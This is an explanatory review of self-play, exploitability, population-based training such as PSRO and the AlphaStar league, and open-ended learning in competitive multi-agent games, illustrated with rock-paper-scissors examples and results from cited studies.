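# Open-ended learning and robustness in competitive multi-agent environments

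## What do "robust" and "open-ended" mean for an agent that faces opponents?

Open-ended learning trains artificial agents with new tasks and opponents that keep appearing as the agent improves. Most game-playing programs are instead trained on one game with fixed rules and a fixed goal, and some have become stronger than any human at that game. Yet superhuman Go programs have still lost to weak opponents that play strangely. Supporters of open-ended learning expect an agent that has played many games to be harder to beat in this way. Evaluating that expectation requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory, most of which can be introduced using rock-paper-scissors.

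### Agents, policies and co-players

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. At each step, the agent observes something about its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. A policy may be random, giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones.

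In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose a move at the same time. The winner receives 1, the loser receives −1, and a tie gives both players 0. The game is zero-sum because the two rewards always add up to zero. A co-player is any other agent in a game, whether or not it is a rival. If a co-player's policy never changes, the learner can treat it as part of the environment. If the co-player is also learning, the environment changes as the learner trains. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists this among the main difficulties of training several agents together. Self-play, the method behind the best-known programs for Go and chess, makes the problem more manageable by training the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself.

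Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses to paper. The three moves can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, so "better" has to mean something other than "beats the previous one".

### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter, and loses a quarter. The opponent gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, and the player loses the same amount. Always playing rock would break even against this player, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 per game. Mixing moves cannot do better than the best single move, so always playing paper is a best response, meaning a policy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent.

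A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and each has an expected score of zero, which is the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the game's value on average against any opponent.

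Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall for a single policy π as

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is the value of the game to the player, b(π) is a best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is the player's expected score against that best response. For the rock-heavy player this comes to 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) has the same quantity from the opponent's side: the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff, or 0.25 − 0.

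In general, if a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who always plays paper earns r − s on average, one who always plays rock earns s − p, and one who always plays scissors earns p − r. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. They sum to zero, so the largest is never negative, and it is zero only when r, p and s all equal one third.

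This measure has two problems. First, it ignores how hard the winning line is to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess agent with one obscure flaw and an agent that always resigns have the same exploitability, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit. Second, computing an exact best response requires a search through the entire game, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. In practice, researchers instead train an adversary, a policy whose only purpose is to beat one fixed agent, the victim. What the adversary wins is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so an adversary that fails may have been a poor one rather than evidence that the victim is robust.

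### Average score and worst case

Against three opponents, each of which always plays a different move, the rock-heavy player loses 0.25 per game to paper, breaks even with rock and gains 0.25 from scissors. Its average is zero, the same as the equilibrium player's, even though only the rock-heavy player has a weakness. If the pool had a few more scissors players, the rock-heavy player would have the higher average.

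Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities on a larger scale in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. They took 43 programs, some of them deliberately weak, from two competitions of the early 2000s in which a match lasts 1,000 throws. They recorded each program's average score across the population and its largest average loss to any single member. The figures below are points per match.

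| Policy | Average score against the population | Heaviest loss to one member |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 |
| Uniformly random | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.15 | 3.65 |

The random player's true exploitability is zero, and the 9.31 is an artefact of taking a maximum over noisy estimates. On average it breaks even against every opponent, even one that plays rock a thousand times in a row. Greenberg beats most of the field and loses almost nothing to any opponent in it.

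The last column of the table shows only what 43 existing programs could do. Lanctot and colleagues also trained new opponents against each program separately, with eight learning runs per program. The average heaviest loss rose from 316.1 points to 420.3. The new opponents found weaknesses that the existing programs had missed, so a good record against a fixed set of opponents is weak evidence of a good worst case.

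### New opponents, new maps, new goals

Exploitability concerns a change of opponent while the game stays the same, but an agent may have to withstand other changes as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) provides a convenient way to separate them. In XLand, the paper's simulated 3D environment, a task consists of a world (the layout and the starting positions), a goal for each player, and the policies of the co-players. Any of these can change while the rest stay fixed.

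- **A new opponent.** Two players both earn reward for holding a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player grabs the purple one and runs, the sensible reply is to fetch the yellow one. If the co-player instead attacks on sight, the agent should stay hidden or strike first.
- **A new map or starting position.** The goals and the co-player are the same, but now walls hide the spheres, and the agent has to search and remember its route.
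- **New rules or goals.** The spheres earn nothing, and the agent scores by staying out of the other player's view. Skill at fetching may be worthless here.

By 2021, agents trained in competitive games had coped with unfamiliar maps and unfamiliar opponents, including top human professionals. But their goals had stayed the same between training and testing, and Stooke and colleagues warn that agents can fail completely when those goals change. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite agents that did badly after even slight changes to their training environment. Calling an agent "robust" therefore means little without specifying which changes it can handle. For two-player zero-sum games, Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, sets the demanding standard that an agent perform well against any opponent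 in any variation of the environment, though the goal of the game still stays the same.

An agent can have a good average score but a bad worst-case score across tasks, just as it can across opponents. Stooke and colleagues object to a plain average because tasks with large rewards dominate it, and because total failure on a small group of tasks barely changes it. The worst-case score can't show progress if even one task is impossible, because every agent then has the same worst score. One solution, which Samvelyan uses, is to measure regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the agent's score, because regret is zero on an impossible task.

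Stooke and colleagues choose a looser target, broad capability. The agent should be competent on as many tasks as possible and fail completely on as few as possible, and they prefer breadth to narrow expertise. No single number measures broad capability, since one agent may fail on fewer tasks while another scores higher on the tasks it can do.

### Performing cold and adapting during play

Greenberg starts each match with no information about who its opponent is. It keeps a set of predictors of the opponent's next move, builds counter-strategies from each, and plays the one that would have done best so far in the match. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it soon plays paper every time. Its play changes because the match history changes, while the program stays the same.

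That is adaptation during play, and it differs from zero-shot performance, which is performance on a new task or opponent without further training on it. The two can overlap. Kirk and colleagues rule out training on the test environments or having data from them in advance, but they note that a policy with a memory of the current episode can still adapt within it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, separates them more clearly. Its agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times in a row. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory, and the network's weights stay frozen. The first attempt shows how well the agent does with no previous experience of the task, and any improvement on later attempts is adaptation. Some tasks require adaptation. For example, if the agent has to combine two objects and hasn't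 been told which two, it can't have learned the answer in training and must experiment.

Fine-tuning is a slower kind of adaptation that changes the agent's weights through a short period of further training on the new task. Stooke and colleagues report large gains after about 30 minutes of fine-tuning on tasks where training from scratch often failed completely. "Quick to adapt" may therefore mean adapting within a few attempts with fixed weights or after brief further training, and success at one does not establish success at the other.

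### What makes learning open-ended

The idea of open-endedness owes much to the study of evolution. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) use the word for a single process that never stops inventing more complex and more novel things, with life on Earth as their model. Ordinary algorithms finish once they have solved their problem. Even search methods that reward novelty stop finding anything new within days, because there are only so many ways to walk or places to reach in a maze. They argue that these methods lack a supply of new problems. In evolution, trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence then made giraffes possible. Games with opponents partly provide this supply, since each new policy is also a new problem for everyone who plays against it.

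Open-ended learning has proved difficult to define. Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, write that researchers do not agree on what separates it from neighbouring ideas such as lifelong learning. The one property they require is that the process, from time to time and over an infinite horizon, produces something an observer considers new.

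Novelty alone lets in too much, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a requirement that the observer can learn from the output. Their observer watches a sequence of artifacts (designs, say, or policies) and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The definition has two conditions:

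- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable is always on the way.
- **Learnability:** for a given artifact T, a longer history t′ > t lowers the expected error, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing static fails on novelty because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and nothing new follows. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from it, or for an alien so expert that none of the designs are new. The time span matters too. Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended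 for only about a month of training, after which novelty levelled off.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because self-play kept producing policies that were new to human experts and that humans could learn from. But AlphaGo plays only Go, so an open-ended process can produce a narrow agent. Broad capability requires a wide range of tasks as well as continued novelty.

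Zhu and Van Roy (2026) further object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies forever without getting any better at earning reward. They propose measuring the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which this requirement grows in proportion to time. A problem with a finite set of actions can never qualify, because identifying the best action takes only a limited amount of information. The objection seems right, but their definition so far covers only bandit problems, in which one agent repeatedly picks an action and collects a reward, with no opponent.

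People who train game-playing agents mostly use "open-ended" in a more practical sense, to describe training in which new tasks or opponents keep appearing in response to what the agent can do, with no fixed final objective. Stooke and colleagues trained their XLand agents this way. Training of this kind counts as open-ended even if it stalls after a month.

### The claim under test

Samvelyan describes a "learning wall" in ordinary training, where an agent that has mastered a fixed set of challenges has nothing left to learn from them and its competence does not extend beyond them. The real world contains more situations and kinds of opponent than anyone could list by hand. The case for open-ended learning as a route to robustness is that an agent trained on a constantly changing supply of both should cope better with ones it has never met. Experiments could test the resulting claim that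 broad capability makes an agent harder to beat and quicker to adapt.

Neither half is true by definition. An agent might score well on thousands of games and still play rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who always plays paper would gain an average of 0.25 per game against it, the same as against a specialist with that habit. Breadth helps only if practice at other games changes how the agent plays this one. The two halves can also conflict. To profit from an opponent's habits, a player must leave the equilibrium, and a cleverer opponent can exploit that departure. Greenberg shows that a program can do well on both counts against 43 known rivals. High scores on held-out games, which are kept out of training for testing, mainly measure breadth. Whether an agent has become harder to beat must be measured separately, using opponents trained to beat it.

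## Why does self-play on a single game leave weaknesses?

### Going in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains an agent until it beats its latest version, makes the winner the new opponent, and repeats. Suppose the first policy in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The best response is to always play paper, the best response to that is to always play scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, where training began.

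Each new policy beats the previous one by a full point per game, the largest possible margin. But exploitability stays at 1, as it does for any player that always makes the same move. A developer who looked only at scores against the previous version would see every new version win.

Changing policies in smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) studies "follow the regularised leader", a family of learning rules in which each player gradually shifts towards whatever would have scored best so far. When two players learn this way in a zero-sum game, their policies can keep returning close to where they started without converging. The paper extends this result from one-move games to games with many moves and hidden information.

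Cycles may also occur in board games where nothing is hidden. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the self-play method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. They then matched three successive versions against one another, with at least 100 games per pairing. Each version beat one of the others and lost to the other, with reported win rates of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63. (The text names the wrong winner for the last result, but only a cycle fits the paper's description.) The 0.54 result is weak evidence, since 100 games leave a standard error of about 0.05.

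### Separating skill from cycles

Self-play works well when beating the latest version of an agent implies beating all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the part of a game where this holds from the part where it fails. A game is symmetric if both players have the same options. If φ(v, w) is agent v's result against agent w, for example v's probability of winning minus one half, then φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

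A game is transitive, in their sense, if every agent has a rating f and each result is simply the difference between two ratings. It is cyclic if every agent's results average to zero across all opponents, so that wins against some always cancel losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

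Here f(v) is v's average result against all the agents, and c(v, w) is the part of the result that the ratings don't explain. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to language model alignment, proves that no other split meets both conditions.

Suppose agent A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. If each matchup is scored as the win rate minus 0.5, with zero for an agent's match against its own copy, the average scores are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

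| Match | Result φ | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The lowest-rated agent beats the highest-rated one more than half the time. Self-play that starts from C and always picks the best response would move to B, then to A, and then back to C.

If a game had no cyclic part, a higher rating would help against every opponent, and an agent could in principle train against any of them. In practice, an agent learns little from a much weaker opponent. Under the Elo system used in chess, the win probability flattens out near 1 as the rating gap grows, so small improvements barely change it. Self-play avoids this by supplying an opponent of about the agent's own strength, which helps explain its success at chess and Go.

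The ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. If a second copy of C joins the three agents above, B's average rises to 0.1 and A's falls to 0.05, so B takes first place even though no agent has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that paper appears to dominate in a pool containing only rock and paper. Similarly, an unbeaten agent may just not have faced a strategy that beats it.

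Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games chosen for being highly non-transitive. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas, the higher bid takes each area, and whoever takes more areas wins. The split (5, 5, 0) loses to (0, 6, 4), which loses to (4, 0, 6), which loses to (5, 5, 0). The second game, differentiable Lotto, is a smooth relative of Blotto. With equal training budgets, the final self-play agent did worse in both games than the output of three methods that train a population. Part of this weakness came from discarding the earlier agents. When self-play was evaluated on all the agents it had produced, it still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it did slightly better than two of the three population methods.

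### The spinning top

Cycles probably matter more at some skill levels than at others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the set of all policies for a game to a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the amount of cycling among policies of similar skill. Few policies lose to everyone, so the top is narrow at the bottom. At middling skill there are many styles, each good against some of the others. At the highest skill levels, few styles remain, and skill decides most games. Czarnecki and colleagues expect this shape in games people play for pleasure, because such games reward practice and leave room for different styles.

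"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, each of which beats the next. Each player uses its opening stones to encode an identity number. Both players then look up who should win that pairing in a shared table and play accordingly. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that training runs into them.

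To look for this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 agents per game, recorded how each did against every other, and sorted them into "Nash clusters". The first cluster contains the agents with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium of the full results table. They then removed those agents and computed a new equilibrium for the rest to get the second cluster, and so on. In a purely transitive game, each cluster has one agent, whereas rock, paper and scissors all belong to a single cluster. Larger clusters thus indicate more cycling at that level of strength. In all nine real games they tested, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength.

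The evidence from the nine real games is limited. Eight were small enough for simple search programs to play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents were these programs run at different depths and with different random seeds, some of them deliberately trying to lose, so they are not an even sample of policies. The ninth game was StarCraft II, with 900 agents saved from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. Later agents had trained to beat earlier ones, which had never trained to defend against them, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the shape. Some games also don't fit the shape. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing with skill because a stronger player has to mix over more allocations, and a three-card version of poker behaves similarly.

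Data from human players also support this. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analyzed more than a billion online games and found the most cycling at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi. Both studies group people by rating, which hides differences of style within a group. Li and colleagues also used the Elo formula to fill in results between groups that had never played each other. That formula allows no cycles, so if the missing results were mostly among very strong and very weak players, the method could account for some of the drop in cycling at both ends of the rating range.

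This picture may explain why self-play can do well in Go or chess despite the cycles. An agent that starts with a search procedure, or by imitating human experts, begins above the widest part of the top. But the guarantee between clusters is only that the higher one, if it plays its best mixture of agents, will at least break even with the lower one. A single agent near the narrow tip may still lose to a particular agent far below it, which is how superhuman Go programs have lost to otherwise weak opponents.

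### Overfitting to a training partner

An agent can also learn habits that work only with the partner it trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a pair of agents together, each treating the other as part of the environment, and repeated the run several times, changing only the random seed. Then they paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and averaged the two players' combined reward over 100 episodes. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average for agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs.

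In laser tag, players see only part of a grid world. A player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the other player back to a starting point. In "gathering" they collect apples, and in "pathfind" both score when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together (D) | From different runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
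| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(On the middle map, the two averages give 60.7% instead of the printed 62.5%.)

When paired with players they had not trained with, agents lost more than two thirds of their reward on the largest map, even though all of them had trained under identical conditions. The loss was greater on larger maps, where each player saw a smaller share of the map. It was almost zero in gathering and pathfind, presumably because success there depends little on what the other player does.

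These figures don't measure exploitability, because laser tag isn't zero-sum (being hit costs a player no points) and a fall in combined reward doesn't show whose reward fell. The experiment does show that good results with a training partner can depend heavily on that partner's habits. Pure self-play seems at least as vulnerable, since the partner is a copy of the agent and shares its habits. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) describes a similar problem over time, in which learned policies often fit an opponent's recent behaviour and neglect strategies they met earlier.

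### Positions that never come up

Two similar players also tend to reach similar positions from game to game. Li and colleagues report that a Xiangqi player typically has 30 to 80 legal moves per turn and that games run past 40 moves. Suppose a game lasts 40 turns, and the player to move always has 30 legal moves but considers only three. The pair can then reach 3^40 of the 30^40 possible lines of play, or one in 10^40. A neural network can apply what it learned in familiar positions to unfamiliar ones, and must do so to play at all, but self-play alone does not test whether those lessons hold in positions the pair never reaches.

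As a self-play agent improves, it can forget how to punish bad moves because it stops facing them. For example, an odd opening may lose to one precise reply. Early in training, the agent tries the opening, loses and drops it. Its copy drops it too, so the agent stops practicing the reply, and later updates to the network may erase it. The agent may then fail to punish an opponent that plays the opening.

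An equilibrium policy may fail to punish a strange move as harshly as possible, but its guarantee must hold even against an opponent who deliberately heads for odd positions. Self-play puts little pressure on the agent to meet that standard. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) argue that self-play rewards exploration only when it soon helps the agent win, so agents can get stuck with a locally good style of play. They offer this as a motive for their own method and do not measure how many positions self-play misses. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that a highly exploitable policy may satisfy the demand to beat its previous version, and they cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a self-play agent for the video game Dota 2.

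### When self-play has guarantees

In two-player zero-sum games, some forms of self-play do approach an equilibrium. The oldest is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. After k rounds, the average changes as follows:

new average = k/(k + 1) × old average + 1/(k + 1) × best response

If the player starts again with rock, the best response is paper, and the average of the two is half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best response to that mixture, so the average becomes one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors now tie as best responses, and adding scissors makes the average a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The exploitability of the average falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. Each best response alone still has an exploitability of 1, so the player must keep and play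 the average.

A second way to stop the circling is regularisation, which changes the rewards. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* presents several such changes that guarantee convergence, though to a slightly altered equilibrium. The original equilibrium can be recovered if it gives every action some probability.

The conditions behind these results are hard to meet with neural networks. According to Karthikeyan and Pant, fictitious play tolerates approximate best responses only if the errors shrink to zero. The size of the updates must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without bound. In practice, training stops each best response early to save computing time. It can also stall in a local optimum, and the network may be unable to represent the required policy. The average policy usually has to be approximated too, often by a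 second network.

Such errors appeared even in Leduc poker, a benchmark with a six-card deck. In 2017 experiments, Lanctot and colleagues found that exploitability fell at first and then levelled off. A neural version of fictitious play eventually reached lower exploitability than their own methods, probably because it learned a more accurate average strategy deep in the game tree.

Better theory has not clearly produced better agents. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in 7,000 training runs on five games where exploitability could be computed exactly. Researchers had developed many of these methods, including ones built on fictitious play, because they thought plain self-play failed in games with hidden information. None of the more elaborate families outperformed generic policy gradient methods,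 which make an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. Cycling may therefore do less damage in practice than rock-paper-scissors suggests. But outperforming other methods does not make a method unexploitable, and the comparison covers only games small enough to compute an exact best response, which rules out full-sized Go.

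## Does training against many different opponents remove the weaknesses?

An agent that trains only against itself encounters a narrow range of play. One possible remedy is to train it against more varied opponents while keeping the rules of the game fixed. For these opponents, researchers have used past versions of the agent, agents trained to attack it, and programs written by language models.

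### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed the most influential recipe in 2017 and called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. **Fill in a payoff table.** Every policy plays every opposing policy many times, and the table records the average scores.
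2. **Solve the table.** The table defines a small game in which a "move" is the choice of a policy. Its solution is a mixture over the population, typically a Nash equilibrium.
3. **Train a new policy.** At the start of each training game, the learner meets an opponent drawn from the mixture. Those opponents stay frozen, so the learner can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. **Add the new policy to the population** and return to the first step.

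Suppose the population for rock-paper-scissors starts with a single policy that always plays rock.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock in the payoff table, so the equilibrium of this small game is to play only paper. Scissors then beats that equilibrium by a full point. In round 3, the population contains all three moves, the mixture is the equilibrium of the full game, and no new policy can gain against it. Simple self-play would have gone back to rock at this point, but PSRO still has paper in its population, and paper beats rock.

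Exploitability stayed at 1 for two rounds and then dropped to zero, so a PSRO run that stops early may not have reduced it at all. Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case because its equilibrium uses every move. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many longer games need only a small share of the possible policies. With exact best responses, the mixture's exploitability eventually reaches zero in a two-player zero-sum game. But Rudolph and colleagues point out that this can take many rounds, and each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

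The choice of mixture matters too. PSRO becomes the circular procedure of training only against the last version if all the weight goes on the newest policy, and it becomes fictitious play if every policy gets equal weight. An equilibrium mixture often gives some policies no weight, as with rock in round 2, so the learner gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee each of m policies a probability of at least γ/m. In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability. With that value, rock would keep a fifth of the weight in round 2, and the mixture's exploitability would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 1.

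Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version of PSRO, with ten levels of policies training at once, on the laser tag games in which independently trained agents had done badly with agents from other training runs. On the largest map, the combined reward of agents from different runs nearly tripled, to 15.90, and the share of reward lost by switching partners fell from 71.7% to 15.0%. Agents that had trained together scored slightly less than before, at 18.72. Five levels did almost as well as ten, with a loss of 15.6%.

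In Leduc poker, training against varied opponents improved the average score more than the worst case. The PSRO populations won more from a set of fixed opponents than neural fictitious play did, even though they ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the PSRO policies had learned to recognise and exploit flaws in weaker players.

### The AlphaStar league

The best-known use of a large population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. Its designers wanted a single strong agent at the end instead of a mixture, so they organised the population around that agent. Every agent began as a network trained to imitate human games, and from time to time each added a frozen copy of itself to a growing pool, the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning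 Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) lists three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** trained against themselves and against all the frozen players. They were the intended product.
- **Main exploiters** trained against the main agents only, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** trained against all the frozen players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

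Exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. After adding a copy of itself to the league, an exploiter could restart from the imitation network, which gave it a chance of finding a different weakness.

Drawing opponents evenly from a large league wastes games on players the agent already beats. AlphaStar's training therefore favoured hard opponents, using a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. If agent A beats frozen player B with probability w, the chance of drawing B is proportional to (1 − w)^p, and a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent beats three players 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and p is 2. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so about 76% of the games are against the hardest opponent and about 1% against the easiest. If an old strategy starts beating the agent again, the rule automatically draws it more often.

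In DeepMind's comparisons of training methods, plain self-play gave agents a high Elo rating but made them more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves, which showed why training against past opponents mattered. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the full system reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

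That ranking comes from online games against people, so it is closer to a measure of average performance than of worst-case performance. The league's exploiters searched for the worst case but missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a follow-up from 2023, gave each exploiter a particular goal. These exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league. A league's robustness is therefore limited by which weaknesses its exploiters can find. League training also takes a lot of computing, most of which goes into agents that nobody intends to use.

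### Does a larger population help?

AlphaStar combined many techniques, so it is hard to tell how much population size contributed. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) isolates the effect of population size in two small zero-sum games. Czempin and Gleave trained one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that differed only in the random seed of their networks. Training alternated between the protagonist and the opponents, and each of them got 25 million timesteps. They then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million timesteps. For each setting, they used five protagonists and trained three adversaries against each one.

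The experiments measured how long an adversary had to train before it outperformed its victim. This shows how hard a weakness is to find, but the experiments did not compute exploitability itself.

The first game was laser tag, altered so that a tagged player loses a point. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to outperform victims trained by self-play. They generally needed longer against victims trained with larger populations of opponents (20, 40, 60 and 80), though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as long as against self-play, and each increase in population size added less time than the one before.

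This improvement took about two billion timesteps of training, 25 million each for the protagonist and 80 opponents, but added fewer than 15 million timesteps to the attacker's training. Czempin and Gleave argue that the method may still be worthwhile when the defender can limit how often outsiders play against the agent, or has spare computing power once ordinary self-play has stopped improving.

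Adversaries that kept training eventually overcame this protection and beat the population-trained victims on average. Oddly, their average performance against self-play victims got worse after about 20 million timesteps. Czempin and Gleave think training against self-play victims was less stable, and only some of them happened to be robust. So which method looks safer in laser tag depends partly on how long the adversary trains.

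In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. At first no adversary could outperform its victim. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless messages. Players should ignore these messages, but when there were 50 or more possible messages, adversaries learned to use them to defeat self-play victims.

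Training with two opponents made the aggressor much more robust. To exploit it, an adversary then had to train for at least as many timesteps as the aggressor had. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better than two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the necessary population depends on how many broad strategies a game contains, and Simple Push has only a few. That would also explain the poor returns in laser tag. Eighty opponents that differ only by random seed may behave alike in many ways, and they ask whether fewer opponents, trained to be as different as possible, could work as well.

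### Opponents chosen for their differences

Quality-diversity search is one way to produce deliberately varied opponents. It keeps an archive of the best solution of each kind, whereas ordinary optimisation keeps only the best solution overall. A slow but unusual strategy therefore does not have to compete with a fast, conventional one. In MAP-Elites, the most widely used version, the researcher picks a few features of behaviour and divides them into a grid. Each new solution competes only with the one already in its cell.

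*Foundation Model Self-Play*, by Dharna and colleagues, applies this idea to policies written as computer code. The system gives a language model some existing policies and the result of a match between two of them, and the model writes a program with a new strategy. The system converts this program into a list of 64 numbers and uses them to find similar programs in the archive. The model then judges whether the program is new compared with these, and if it is, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the program competes with its nearest neighbour for a place in the archive, and the better one stays. Because the strategies are code, the search can move from a simple rule of thumb to a planning algorithm in one step, which small changes to a neural network would rarely achieve.

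Dharna and colleagues tested this method and three simpler ones on Car Tag, a chase in which the pursuer is faster but turns badly. The pursuer has 1,000 timesteps to catch the evader. If it succeeds at step 400, the evader scores 0.4 and the pursuer 0.6. Each method used the language model GPT-4o to produce 250 policies per side. The score for each match-up is an average over 100 random starting positions.

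| Method | How it chooses policies | Result in Car Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity self-play | Keeps the good and the different | Strong pursuers and evaders; best combined score for quality and variety |
| Vanilla self-play | Improves one policy per side | Highest-rated evader; less variety |
| Novelty search | Keeps only the different | Wide variety; weak evaders |
| Open loop | Asks for new policies without giving results | Strong pursuers; weak evaders |

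The best quality-diversity pursuers equalled or beat two human-designed pursuers, and the best evaders matched a human-designed evader. But when the best policies from each method met in a tournament, the differences were not statistically significant. The open-loop pursuers did well without any feedback, probably because the model had already learned how to steer a pursuer from textbooks and public code. Dharna and colleagues also used the approach in a language-model security game, where it generated both attacks and defences.

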